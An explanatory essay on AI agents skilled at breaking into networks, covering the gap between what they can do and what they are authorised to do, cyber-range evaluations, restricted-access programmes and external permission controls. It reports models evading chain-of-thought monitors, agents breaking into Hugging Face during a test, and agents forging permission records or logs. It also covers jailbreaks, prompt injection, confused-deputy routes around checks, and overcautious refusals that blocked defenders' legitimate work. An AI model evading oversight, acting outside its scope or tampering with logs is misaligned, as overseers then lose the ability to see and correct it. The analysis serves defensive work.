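# Capability, authorisation and oversight of AI agents with strong cyber capabilities

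## What an AI agent can do, what it may do, and how well people can watch it

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Some agents have become good at finding weaknesses in computer networks and using them to break in. Companies can use this skill to find weak points in their own systems, and criminals can use it to find them in other people's. Even when no criminal is involved, an agent that can break into systems can do things that nobody, including the people who run it, has allowed. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how to control such agents. Some would restrict who may use the strongest models. Others rely on permissions that separate software enforces, or on training the model to hold back, and some want developers to slow down until people can watch agents better.

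Each of these positions depends on the relationship between what the agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and how well people can see and stop what it does. These are easy to conflate, and doing so causes much confusion.

### The terms, through a hired security tester

A retailer hires a security tester to find out whether an outsider could break into its web shop. The contract lets her test the shop's servers for two weeks, using two test accounts, and rules out the payroll system. She is good at her work and could probably get into payroll too.

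The retailer is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who can grant it authority. The contract is an *authorisation*, which permits particular actions on particular systems. Those actions and systems are its *scope*. A principal can grant only the authority it has. If an outside bank handles the shop's payments, the retailer cannot authorise an attempt to break into the bank's systems, even if the contract includes one.

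Her *capability* is everything she could do with her skill, her laptop, the accounts she holds and the network she is connected to, whether or not anyone allows it. A careful retailer gives her only the access her current task needs, a rule security engineers call *least privilege*. It may also keep payroll on a separate network with no connection to the shop. This *isolation* is a technical barrier that keeps her out of other systems even if she tries to reach them.

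*Oversight* is people's ability to see and understand what an agent does, and to stop or correct it in time. *Monitoring*, which means inspecting the agent's actions and reasoning, is one part of oversight. If the retailer recorded every command the tester typed but didn't read the recording until the following Monday, it would have thorough monitoring but very little oversight, because the tester might already have finished by then.

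*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a language model working in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. "Plan" here means output that would count as planning if a person produced it, and implies nothing about the underlying machinery. Software called a harness runs the loop, turns the model's text into actions, and can include approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for a person. A scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services, and some scaffolds widen the range of actions it can take. The same model may be able to affect almost nothing from a chat window but a great deal with a command line and a set of passwords, so capability is a property of the whole system rather than the model alone.

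Many models also write text while working towards an answer or an action. This text is called their *chain of thought*. It is roughly the tester's running notebook, and a monitor, human or software, can read it alongside the record of her commands. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's chain of thought and actions together. It varies between models and can get worse as models get better at other things. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a finding by OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

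A human tester knows that if she wanders into payroll, she may lose her next contract or face prosecution. Shajari (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that organisations can tolerate giving trusted staff wide authority because those staff are bound by professional duty, supervised and liable to punishment. Someone who is able and formally permitted to do something may still hold back because the moment is wrong. An AI agent has no career to lose, so any restraint it shows has to come from its training or from controls around it.

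### The set K and the set A

In Shajari's notation, K is the set of actions an agent can technically produce "given its model, tools, credentials, and execution environment", and A is the ceiling on authority that the principal declares for that agent. In its full form, A lists permitted actions and limits on resources, amounts, duration, delegation and so on. A request falls within A if it is for a permitted action and stays within every limit. An agent's abilities and assigned role add nothing to A. For example, an agent told to act as a research analyst may be able to build and submit a valid share order, but the order is unauthorised if A does not cover placing orders.

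The agent does useful work where the set of actions it can take (K) overlaps with the set it is authorised to take (A). An action in A but outside K is only a disappointment, as when the retailer permits a test of the shop's encryption and the tester doesn't know how to do one. The dangerous actions are those in K but not in A. A weak agent has few of these almost regardless of its permissions, so a principal can be careless without much harm. As the agent becomes more capable, every new ability that A does not cover adds to them.

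This is why a capability score alone cannot tell a principal how dangerous an agent is, and why a list of permissions cannot either. (A principal could also empty the region by permitting everything, which would solve nothing. The notation helps only if A is a ceiling that someone has thought about.)

People ordinarily blur two further distinctions when they talk about "permission". The first is between standing authority and permission for a single action. In Shajari's example, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but an $8,000 order still has to wait because its compliance clearance has not arrived. The second is between capability and what is feasible at the moment. The tester may know how to probe the payment page but be unable to do so because it is down for maintenance. She can act again when the page comes back, but its return gives her no new permission.

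The authority that is justified for an agent can also fall below the ceiling while the ceiling stays the same. Suppose a company evaluates an agent and then updates it. The evaluation is still authentic, but it may no longer apply to the updated agent, in which case the company has reason to allow less until it has new evidence. Shajari calls the authority that remains justified the *effective authority*, which never exceeds A. His definitions are useful on their own, but he tested the scheme only in a simulated trading system, and those tests do not show that it would contain an agent skilled at intrusion.

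### Why skill at breaking in differs from other skills

An agent that is skilled at breaking into systems can enlarge K during a task, because K is defined partly by the agent's credentials and environment. Most other skills leave K roughly unchanged. An agent that improves at translation or tax law, for example, does better work with the same accounts and tools. But if an agent obtains a password partway through a task, K grows while A stays the same. A principal who compared the two sets only at the start of the task has checked A against an outdated K.

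The tester in the earlier example finds a file containing an administrator's password on one of the retailer's servers. The retailer pays her to find such things, but using the password on the payroll system is outside her scope. The password may also open the machine that stores her own account's permissions and the one that keeps the logs of her visit. If she altered those records, the permission table would list access that nobody granted, and the log would show little activity.

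Forging a table entry would not change A, because the contract defines A and the retailer has not decided to change it. But the software that checks requests against A would be using a false copy, and so would the people reading the logs. One skill can therefore enlarge K, weaken the enforcement of A and undermine the oversight that would have caught either problem.

Shajari's design assumes that the agent cannot modify the policy, the ceiling or the state of the enforcement software, and its protection holds only if every consequential action passes through a checkpoint that the agent cannot bypass. This seems a fair engineering assumption for an agent that trades shares, but it cannot be taken for granted for an agent whose skill is bypassing checkpoints.

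Other skills can have a similar effect. A persuasive agent could talk an employee into revealing a password, and an agent with a budget could buy access. But both methods require the agreement of a person who may become suspicious, while an intrusion through a software flaw needs nobody's agreement. K does not grow without limit, however. If payroll really has no connection to the shop, the administrator's password is useless from the tester's position. Much then depends on whether the isolation is as complete as its builders believe.

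### How many unauthorised actions get through

The number of unauthorised actions that people miss depends on how much an agent does as well as on how well it behaves. If an agent takes N actions a day, a share p of them are unauthorised, and monitoring catches a share d of those, then the number missed each day is N × p × (1 − d). The figures below are illustrative, not measured.

| | At first | Later |
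|---|---|---|
| Actions a day (N) | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share out of scope (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Out-of-scope actions a day | 10 | 50 |
| Share caught (d) | 99% | 95% |
| Missed a day | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Missed a year | about 37 | about 910 |

The later agent leaves its scope half as often as the earlier one, but monitors miss 25 times as many of its out-of-scope actions per day. A developer would most naturally publish the first measure, by which the later agent is better. Because the later agent is used ten times as much, it takes five times as many out-of-scope actions even at half the rate. Monitors also miss 5% of those actions instead of 1%, which multiplies the number missed by five again. To keep missed actions at 0.1 a day with the later agent's behaviour, monitors would have to catch 99.8% of out-of-scope actions. If detection stayed at 95%, the agent would have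 to leave its scope no more than once in five million actions.

Detection rates need not fall as agents improve, because monitors may improve too and a company can buy more of them. The calculation shows only that an agent can misbehave less often per action while much more of its misbehaviour goes undetected. A claim such as "twice as well behaved" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of actions and the detection rate.

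The average number of misses also leaves out severity. Opening the wrong configuration file and copying a customer database each count as one. The average also reveals little about how misses cluster. If misses were independent, at least one would occur on about one day in ten at first and on more than nine days in ten later. But copies of one model are likely to go wrong in the same circumstances, and a monitor that overlooks one such action will probably overlook the rest, so 37 misses a year might all happen in one afternoon.

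With a cyber-capable agent, d may also not stay constant. A single early action that goes undetected could give the agent access to the logs, after which the 99% figure would no longer apply.

### The present level of skill

Much of the public evidence on how far K now extends comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built by experts, in which an agent receives a goal and works towards it alone over many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a small corporate network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously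 compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a later, harder test on a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range had taken five months to develop, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to go unsolved for much longer, as Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports. Most runs took much longer than the five hours in that headline. Help Net Security's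 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. Automated protection ran on the network's machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alarms. The network was small and had no real users. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though it gave them no login credentials. The error made K larger than the environment's designers knew, even though they specialise in testing such agents.

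AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and pointed to original security research by the models that it had not seen before. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defence, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Both can be right, because a model may be stronger than the test could show, and a well-run company may still have obstacles that the test did not.

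Scores such as 3 in 10 also make it hard to treat K as a set with a sharp boundary. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is repeated success. An employer needs reliability, but it matters less for an unauthorised intrusion, because one success may be enough and, on the figures above, another attempt costs a few hundred dollars at most. Reliability would matter more if a defender noticed the failed attempts. On "The Last Ones", setting off an alarm had no consequences, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform where a clumsy attempt ends the operation.

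In all of these runs, the researchers told the agents to take over the networks, so doing so was inside A. The results therefore measure K, but not how often an agent leaves its scope uninvited. Developers test that separately. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its "authorized scope" better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also meets OpenAI's Critical level for cyber skill, which is a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. By OpenAI's account, Astra is therefore better at keeping to its scope and also able to do far more outside it. Agents do not always behave well in tests, and AISI has had to publish an incident report on how agents behaved in one of its exercises.

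## The case for restricting who may use the strongest cyber capabilities

One response to agents with this much skill is to control who can direct them. The more capable a model is, the more harm a criminal could do with it. Developers can measure capability before they release a model. If they run the model on their own servers, they can also decide which customers get which abilities, and change those decisions later. On this view, developers should test every model and, once one is strong enough to enable serious attacks, reserve its dangerous abilities for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. The retailer does much the same when it checks a tester's references before giving her any accounts.

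The case for restriction is strongest where mistakes are hard to undo. A developer that restricts too much can widen access later, though some defensive work will have been delayed. But nobody can recall an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to run and modify. Companies also don't have to wait for better training or monitoring before restricting access, because they already know how to check identities and close accounts.

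### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, bases a procedure on this argument. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High level for cyber capability when it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

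A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. (An exploit is a working way to use a flaw, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack.)
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

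At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, because a model this capable is dangerous even before release. The framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems such a model might attack. It also strictly requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, although OpenAI writes that standard itself.

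To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. Testers use the best tools available and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the company treats the result as a lower bound on what others might get out of the model. An internal group of leaders then reviews the scores, can ask for deeper study by experts, and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Outside experts may advise, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

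The procedure affected how OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased model. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. One large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. The threshold therefore tightened the conditions of development and contributed to a delay of some weeks.

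### Why OpenAI rated Astra as Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the rating, reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), says this score may be inflated because Astra could have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

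Other results in the system card show a similar gap between the two models. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests in the table.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (four attempts) | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software modelled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
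| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (solved at least once) | Carry out long attack operations | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The expert assessments bear more directly on the first Critical condition, which requires the model to work without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra found new flaws in a widely used browser and built a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

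Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. One browser and one operating system may also not count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI's case for the rating therefore depends partly on what "many" and "hardened" mean.

I would not hold that against the rating, since the framework treats every test as a lower bound and an unnecessary Critical rating costs much less than a missed one. A company that loses money when it delays a product also has a reason to rate the product too low. (It has some reason to rate it too high as well, because "our model is dangerously good at this" is an effective advertisement.)

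### One model, several levels of access

OpenAI had set up the channel for restricted access before it released Astra. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general-purpose models without the guardrails that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors their use, limits them to approved purposes and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed hardware security keys, which make a stolen password less useful.

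Ordinary customers received Astra with its full cyber safeguards. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. In the system card's comparison, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which defenders imitate attackers, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

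Astra's hacking skill was the same in both measurements, but OpenAI changed what it let users do. Someone who tested only the standard version might conclude, quite wrongly, that Astra can hardly write an exploit.

Daybreak Blue has limits too. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests on a separate test of advanced cyber work, the kind OpenAI reserves for Red. On that test in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model built on GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95% of requests, against 2% for Sol with Blue access. Much of what Red customers gained was a model that refused less, and it was not consistently more skilled than Sol. It beat Sol on one exploit test, but did worse on another under the standard limits and wrote weaker vulnerability reports.

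Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, refuses less and is more skilled. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical and offered it first to selected Red customers on 5 November. It completed 95% of tasks on a test of remote attacks, all of which Astra refused even with Blue access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the new model also outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks that Astra does not refuse. OpenAI tightened its identity and account requirements for the release and added monitoring.

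### What refusals stop, and whom

For everyone outside the programme, the restriction depends on the model and its surrounding software refusing to help. Attackers use *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model give help it would normally withhold. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an 8.5% success rate would give an attacker a better-than-even chance of succeeding within eight attempts, while the higher success rate against Sol would do so within two.

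Real attempts are not independent, and the model's refusal is only the first obstacle. Smaller programs called classifiers scan the conversation for dangerous content and can block an answer. OpenAI can also apply stricter refusals to a suspicious account or close it. Four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks of the whole system and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI, which had privileged access to the model's reasoning, did find new ones in its own searches and added protections against them. It thinks any model of this kind is likely to have some widely reusable jailbreaks.

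A refusal rate also does not show how harmful the remaining answers are. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports 225 automated attacks on each of two older models. A software judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 40% of them, but a researcher who read all of those responses found no usable harmful content. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. The exact rates are uncertain because only one person checked the responses, but three automated graders, using a looser standard that also counts partial compliance, likewise found GPT-4o to be the more harmful of the two. Many of Astra's answers to the 8.5% of requests it did not refuse could similarly be of little use to an attacker.

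Refusals also stop defenders. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear related to security. The company acknowledges in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the limits on access will keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

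Restricting access is difficult because attackers and defenders often need the same thing. A programmer who finds a flaw may need a proof-of-concept exploit to learn whether it is urgent, and standard Astra will almost never write one. Daybreak Blue largely solves this for the people it admits. But a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may have the same need and never apply for access.

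### Is the model the right thing to restrict?

Riegler and colleagues raise the more basic objection that capability depends on the whole system, so a policy that restricts only the model controls just one part of what makes an attack possible.

They tested this with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The target was a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine weaknesses. The full system combined several copies of the model with a handmade collection of test inputs, a tool that detects crashes and software that searched for suspicious patterns. It found all nine weaknesses in about four minutes.

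The researchers then removed the handmade inputs, the pattern search and a step that tidied up the model's labels. They counted a weakness as found only if the model produced an input that crashed the program there, or pointed to the right line of code. The model produced a crash for none of the nine weaknesses. It pointed to the right line for two, and correctly identified the type of only one.

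The experiment shows that a whole system's score can be very weak evidence about the model inside it. It does not show that anyone with a small model and some extra software can match Astra. Conventional tools did nearly all the work, and the researchers had revised those tools through five versions against the same nine weaknesses. They accept that the perfect score would not generalise, and base their argument on the difference between the two results.

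A defender of restriction could even cite the experiment as support. The small model was useless for attacks without expert-built software, so an ordinary criminal who cannot get a frontier model gains little from a small one. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker. They reply that governments worry most about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise to build such software, and that others can use it once somebody publishes it.

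Their better evidence comes from AgentFlow, a separate project that automatically searches for better software to put around a model. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. This took 192 specialised processors a week, which most hobbyists could not manage but a state could. An unrestricted model in a good enough system thus did some of the work that restrictions are meant to control.

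The same problem complicated a government's attempt at restriction. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June after its researchers tested the safeguards. The important question was how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do, and there was no agreed way to measure that.

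### How much time restriction buys

If open-weight models eventually match the restricted ones, restriction only delays attackers' access to the same capabilities. The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a software maker using a restricted model needs three months to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix to users. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives ten months after the restricted one, users will have the fix before attackers can use the open-weight model to find the flaw. If it arrives after two months, attackers could exploit the flaw before the fix reaches users.

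AgentFlow's result suggests that the lag is already short for some tasks, but one project is not enough to establish how many months separate open-weight models from Astra across all cyber work. The lag between leading developers can be very short. Anthropic announced its restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 30 April AISI published an evaluation in which another developer's model scored 71.4% on expert cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. The other developer could also restrict its model, which was not open-weight, but Anthropic acting alone could not have kept the capability scarce for even a month.

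A release without adequate safeguards by one developer could lead others to loosen their restrictions. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

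The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers already feel Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

Riegler and colleagues call restricting models necessary but not sufficient, and concede that their own argument partly supports it. If a developer's tests give only a lower bound on what others can get from a model, limiting access is a sensible hedge against capability the tests missed. They also want whoever builds a system around a model to assess the capability of the whole system, though they admit that attackers will ignore this duty.

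This seems right, and it makes the case for restriction more modest without defeating it. Vetting keeps the strongest models from many people who would misuse them and could not build an equivalent, and it gives defenders time to work. OpenAI has used some of that time. It reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that the company sent 304 critical findings from its study of the Linux operating system to the system's maintainers, with proposed fixes. Those fixes, if people install them, will still help after attackers have models of similar strength.

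### When the user is trusted and the agent is not

Vetting also assumes that the danger comes from the user. The Preparedness Framework lists separate safeguards against malicious users and against models that cause harm on their own. Trusted access appears only among the safeguards against malicious users. Those for models include the model's training, its permissions and human oversight of its actions.

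The break-in at Hugging Face was of the second kind. OpenAI was running the evaluation itself, so an identity check would not have turned the user away. Axios reports that the company had switched off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

Trusted access can make this problem harder, because approved users receive models with fewer guardrails. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards adds risks from both misuse and misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended). It advises Daybreak customers to keep their agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet, specify which systems and actions are in scope, and enforce those limits with permissions.

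## The case for narrow permissions enforced outside the model

OpenAI advises its Daybreak customers to specify an agent's scope and enforce it with permissions, which follows an old practice in computer security. Engineers decide what a program may do, and separate software blocks everything else, so they don't have to establish whether the program will behave well. For an AI agent, people set the limits, the model proposes actions, and a check outside the model determines which actions take effect.

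This approach relies on few assumptions about the model. An agent might try to enter the payroll system because it misread its task, because a criminal planted instructions in a file it read, or because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any route. Developers would need a different fix for each problem, but a check that refuses every request to the payroll system works the same way in all three cases. The retailer can also read the rule beforehand, test it with requests of its own, and keep it when the developer replaces the model.

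A sentence in the prompt such as "do not touch payroll" offers no such guarantee. The model processes it along with everything else it reads, and may be less likely to make some requests as a result, but the software that carries out those requests ignores it. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues review 89 sources and likewise conclude that good training cannot make agents safe without explicit controls on their actions.

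### Six controls, from identity to record

Suppose the retailer now gives its security test to an AI agent. The agent first needs its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that other software can tell its requests from those of employees and other agents. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people commonly hand agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to tell later whether the person or the agent acted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry of approved agents. Software should refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running.

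An identity establishes who is making a request, but not what that agent may do. Under least privilege, the retailer grants the agent access only to the shop's server and two test accounts, and only for two weeks. The agencies give everyday examples of bad practice, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

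The agent proves its identity and permissions with credentials, which should expire when the job ends. An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, and NIST notes that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. Some systems also require the sender to prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a copied token is useless on its own. For especially powerful actions, the agencies recommend issuing a credential only when the agent needs it.

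Separate software can then check each *tool call*, which is any request from the model that makes an outside system read, change or send something. The software compares the call's action, target and details with the agent's current permissions. Surapani and colleagues put the authorisation decision at the tool call because many planning steps may separate the call from the person's original request.

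Checking an agent's permissions only once, when it starts, is dangerous. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on approvals stored at start-up, so a criminal who takes over a connected scheduling tool can use account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check each time.

Permissions can also shrink while a task is under way. Shajari handles this by numbering each version of an agent's authority. In his example, a trading agent obtains approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. Software that relied on the earlier approval would submit the order, but Shajari's design rejects it because its version is out of date, and the agent must obtain approval again. The check therefore has to happen at the point where the action takes effect, which may come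 some time after the agent's request.

The last control is a log of requests and decisions that the agent cannot alter. The agencies advise companies to run agents in environments with no write access to logs, and to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The log does not prevent actions by itself, but people can use it to trace an action to whoever authorised it, and to dispute the action if nobody did.

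### When an agent finds another firm's credential

During the test, the agent opens a configuration file on the shop's server and finds a working credential for the settlement system of the bank that handles the shop's payments. Finding the credential is within scope but using it is not, as with the administrator's password that the human tester found.

| Control | What it settles | What it leaves open |
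|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The request comes from the test agent, not the shop's payment software | The bank's system may receive only the payment software's credential |
| Least privilege | The agent may read files on the shop's server, but has no permission for the bank's system | The agent can still read the credential |
| Short-lived credentials | The bank's system rejects the credential if it has expired | The rule has to cover the payment software's credentials as well as the agent's |
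| Check before each call | The agent may not connect to the bank | The check covers only connections that pass through it |
| Revocation | The refused attempt can trigger a pause or narrower permissions | Revocation cannot undo a call that has already gone through |
| Protected record | The retailer has evidence of the discovery and the attempt | Someone has to read the record and warn the bank |

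The check before the call makes the important decision, because the bank's system would accept the credential.

If the retailer had relied on an instruction to "test only our own systems", a well-trained agent would probably have stopped at the same point. But the agent might mistake the bank's system for part of the shop, because the shop's own software connects to it. It might also try the credential to report that it works, as an overeager human tester might. In either case, the instruction would not block the connection.

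The check has a gap too, because the agent could reach the bank through the shop's server. The agent's task may allow it to take control of that server, which has a legitimate connection to the bank. A request sent through the server would reach the bank from the right machine with the right credential, but the check on the agent's tools would register only an in-scope command to the server. The retailer would need a second check on traffic leaving the server, or a test copy of the server with no connection to the bank.

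### The confused deputy

The shop's server has become a *confused deputy*, a program led into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. An AI agent can easily become one because it takes instructions in ordinary language and may have more authority than the people giving them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a company that lets an agent change files across its computers so that it can install security updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs.

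Surapani and colleagues note that a user may ask for something the company forbids, and that a company may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. A check of the agent's permissions alone would approve that user's request to use those tools. A request should therefore pass only if the permissions of both the agent and the user cover it.

The logs need to contain the same information. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a criminal takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays discovery.

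An email agent reads an inbox to which anyone can write. If it follows instructions in a stranger's message, the stranger can act with the inbox owner's authority. Researchers call this *prompt injection*. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness in the model. They distinguish the path by which authority passes between parties from the path by which information reaches the agent. At each tool call, the first path determines what authority is available, and the second determines whether a request prompted by that information may use it.

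This is hard in practice. A model combines everything it has read, so software may be unable to trace an action to the sentence that led to it. A system could treat every action that follows a stranger's email as suspect, but an email assistant could then do very little without asking for approval.

### Passing authority to other agents

An agent may divide its task among other agents that it creates. If each of them inherits all of its permissions, a mistake by any one of them can affect everything the first agent could reach. Permissions should therefore only narrow as they pass from one agent to the next, and an agent must never have a permission that its creator lacks.

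For example, the retailer's test agent might create a helper to read the server's error logs. The helper needs read access to those logs for perhaps an hour. It does not need access to the test accounts, or permission to change files or create its own helpers.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each grant of permissions have an expiry time and that companies record the chain of grants. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. The agencies also suggest using separate agents to coordinate work, read information and take actions. If instructions on a malicious web page then mislead the reading agent, it cannot act on them, though it could still pass them on to an agent that can.

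Narrowing each agent's permissions does not limit what the agents do together. Suppose the test agent may send the server at most 100 requests a minute, so that it doesn't slow the shop. It then creates ten helpers with the same limit. None of the helpers has more authority than the test agent, but together they can send 1,000 requests a minute. Many small look-ups, each within an agent's permissions, can also add up to a copy of the customer database.

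Surapani and colleagues name limits on such totals, which they call aggregation bounds, as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. The other is runtime enforcement, which includes the check before each tool call that much of this approach depends on. They also find few documented deployments that can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. The case for external permissions therefore rests more on the design than on what companies have already built.

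Delegation between companies is harder still. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can set the limits alone only while it governs every agent in the system. Once its agents deal with those of other companies, it depends on shared rules and infrastructure. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps in these.

### What the security agencies and NIST have published

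Cyber security agencies from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation should give an agent little access at first, widen it as evaluations support doing so, and reduce it after failures.

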